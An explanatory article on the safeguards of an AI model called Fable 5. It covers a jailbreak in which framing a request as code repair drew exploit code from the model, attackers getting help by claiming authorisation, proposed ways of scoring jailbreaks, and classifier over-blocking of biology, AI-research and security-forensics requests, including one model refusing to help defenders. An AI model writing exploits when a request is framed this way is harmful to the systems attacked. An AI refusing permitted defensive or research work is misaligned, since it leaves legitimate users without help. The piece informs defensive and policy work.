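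The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's June statement had described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. If so, the jailbreak worked because someone defending a system and someone attacking it can make the same request, and it needed no persuasion or encoding.

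The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, and argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

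The dispute shows that an attack success rate is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. By those criteria, a jailbreak that simply claims permission is easy to find and use, but it matters only if the model can do something that freely available tools can't.

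### What the safeguards cost users

Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't give a rate. Fable already had an unusually wide safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to avoid missing harmful ones. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than none.

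The effect was greatest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these blocks by about 85%. Users could then ask Fable about lab results and symptoms, but they still could not use it for professional research in virology or drug development.

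Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If it protects about as well as the old one, most of the earlier blocks came from releasing the old one quickly and weren't needed for safety. But the company didn't publish attack success rates for the two versions, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting more risk.

Averages over all traffic can hide drawbacks like these. The day after Fable's launch, Fortune (2026) reported on Anthropic's limits on requests related to building advanced AI models. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that could include much of an AI researcher's work. Users couldn't see when the limits applied until Anthropic apologised and made them visible.

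Security teams have a similar problem, which Cisco Talos calls a "safety penalty". In July 2026, when intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a commercial model refused to analyse the forensic data. Yet the attackers in the Talos logs often got help by claiming to be authorised. A model cannot tell from such a claim whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

Verifying users' identities outside the conversation means the model doesn't have to either accept every claim of expertise or reject them all. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life science professionals looser biology safeguards on some of its models. Such checks help only people who can prove who they are.
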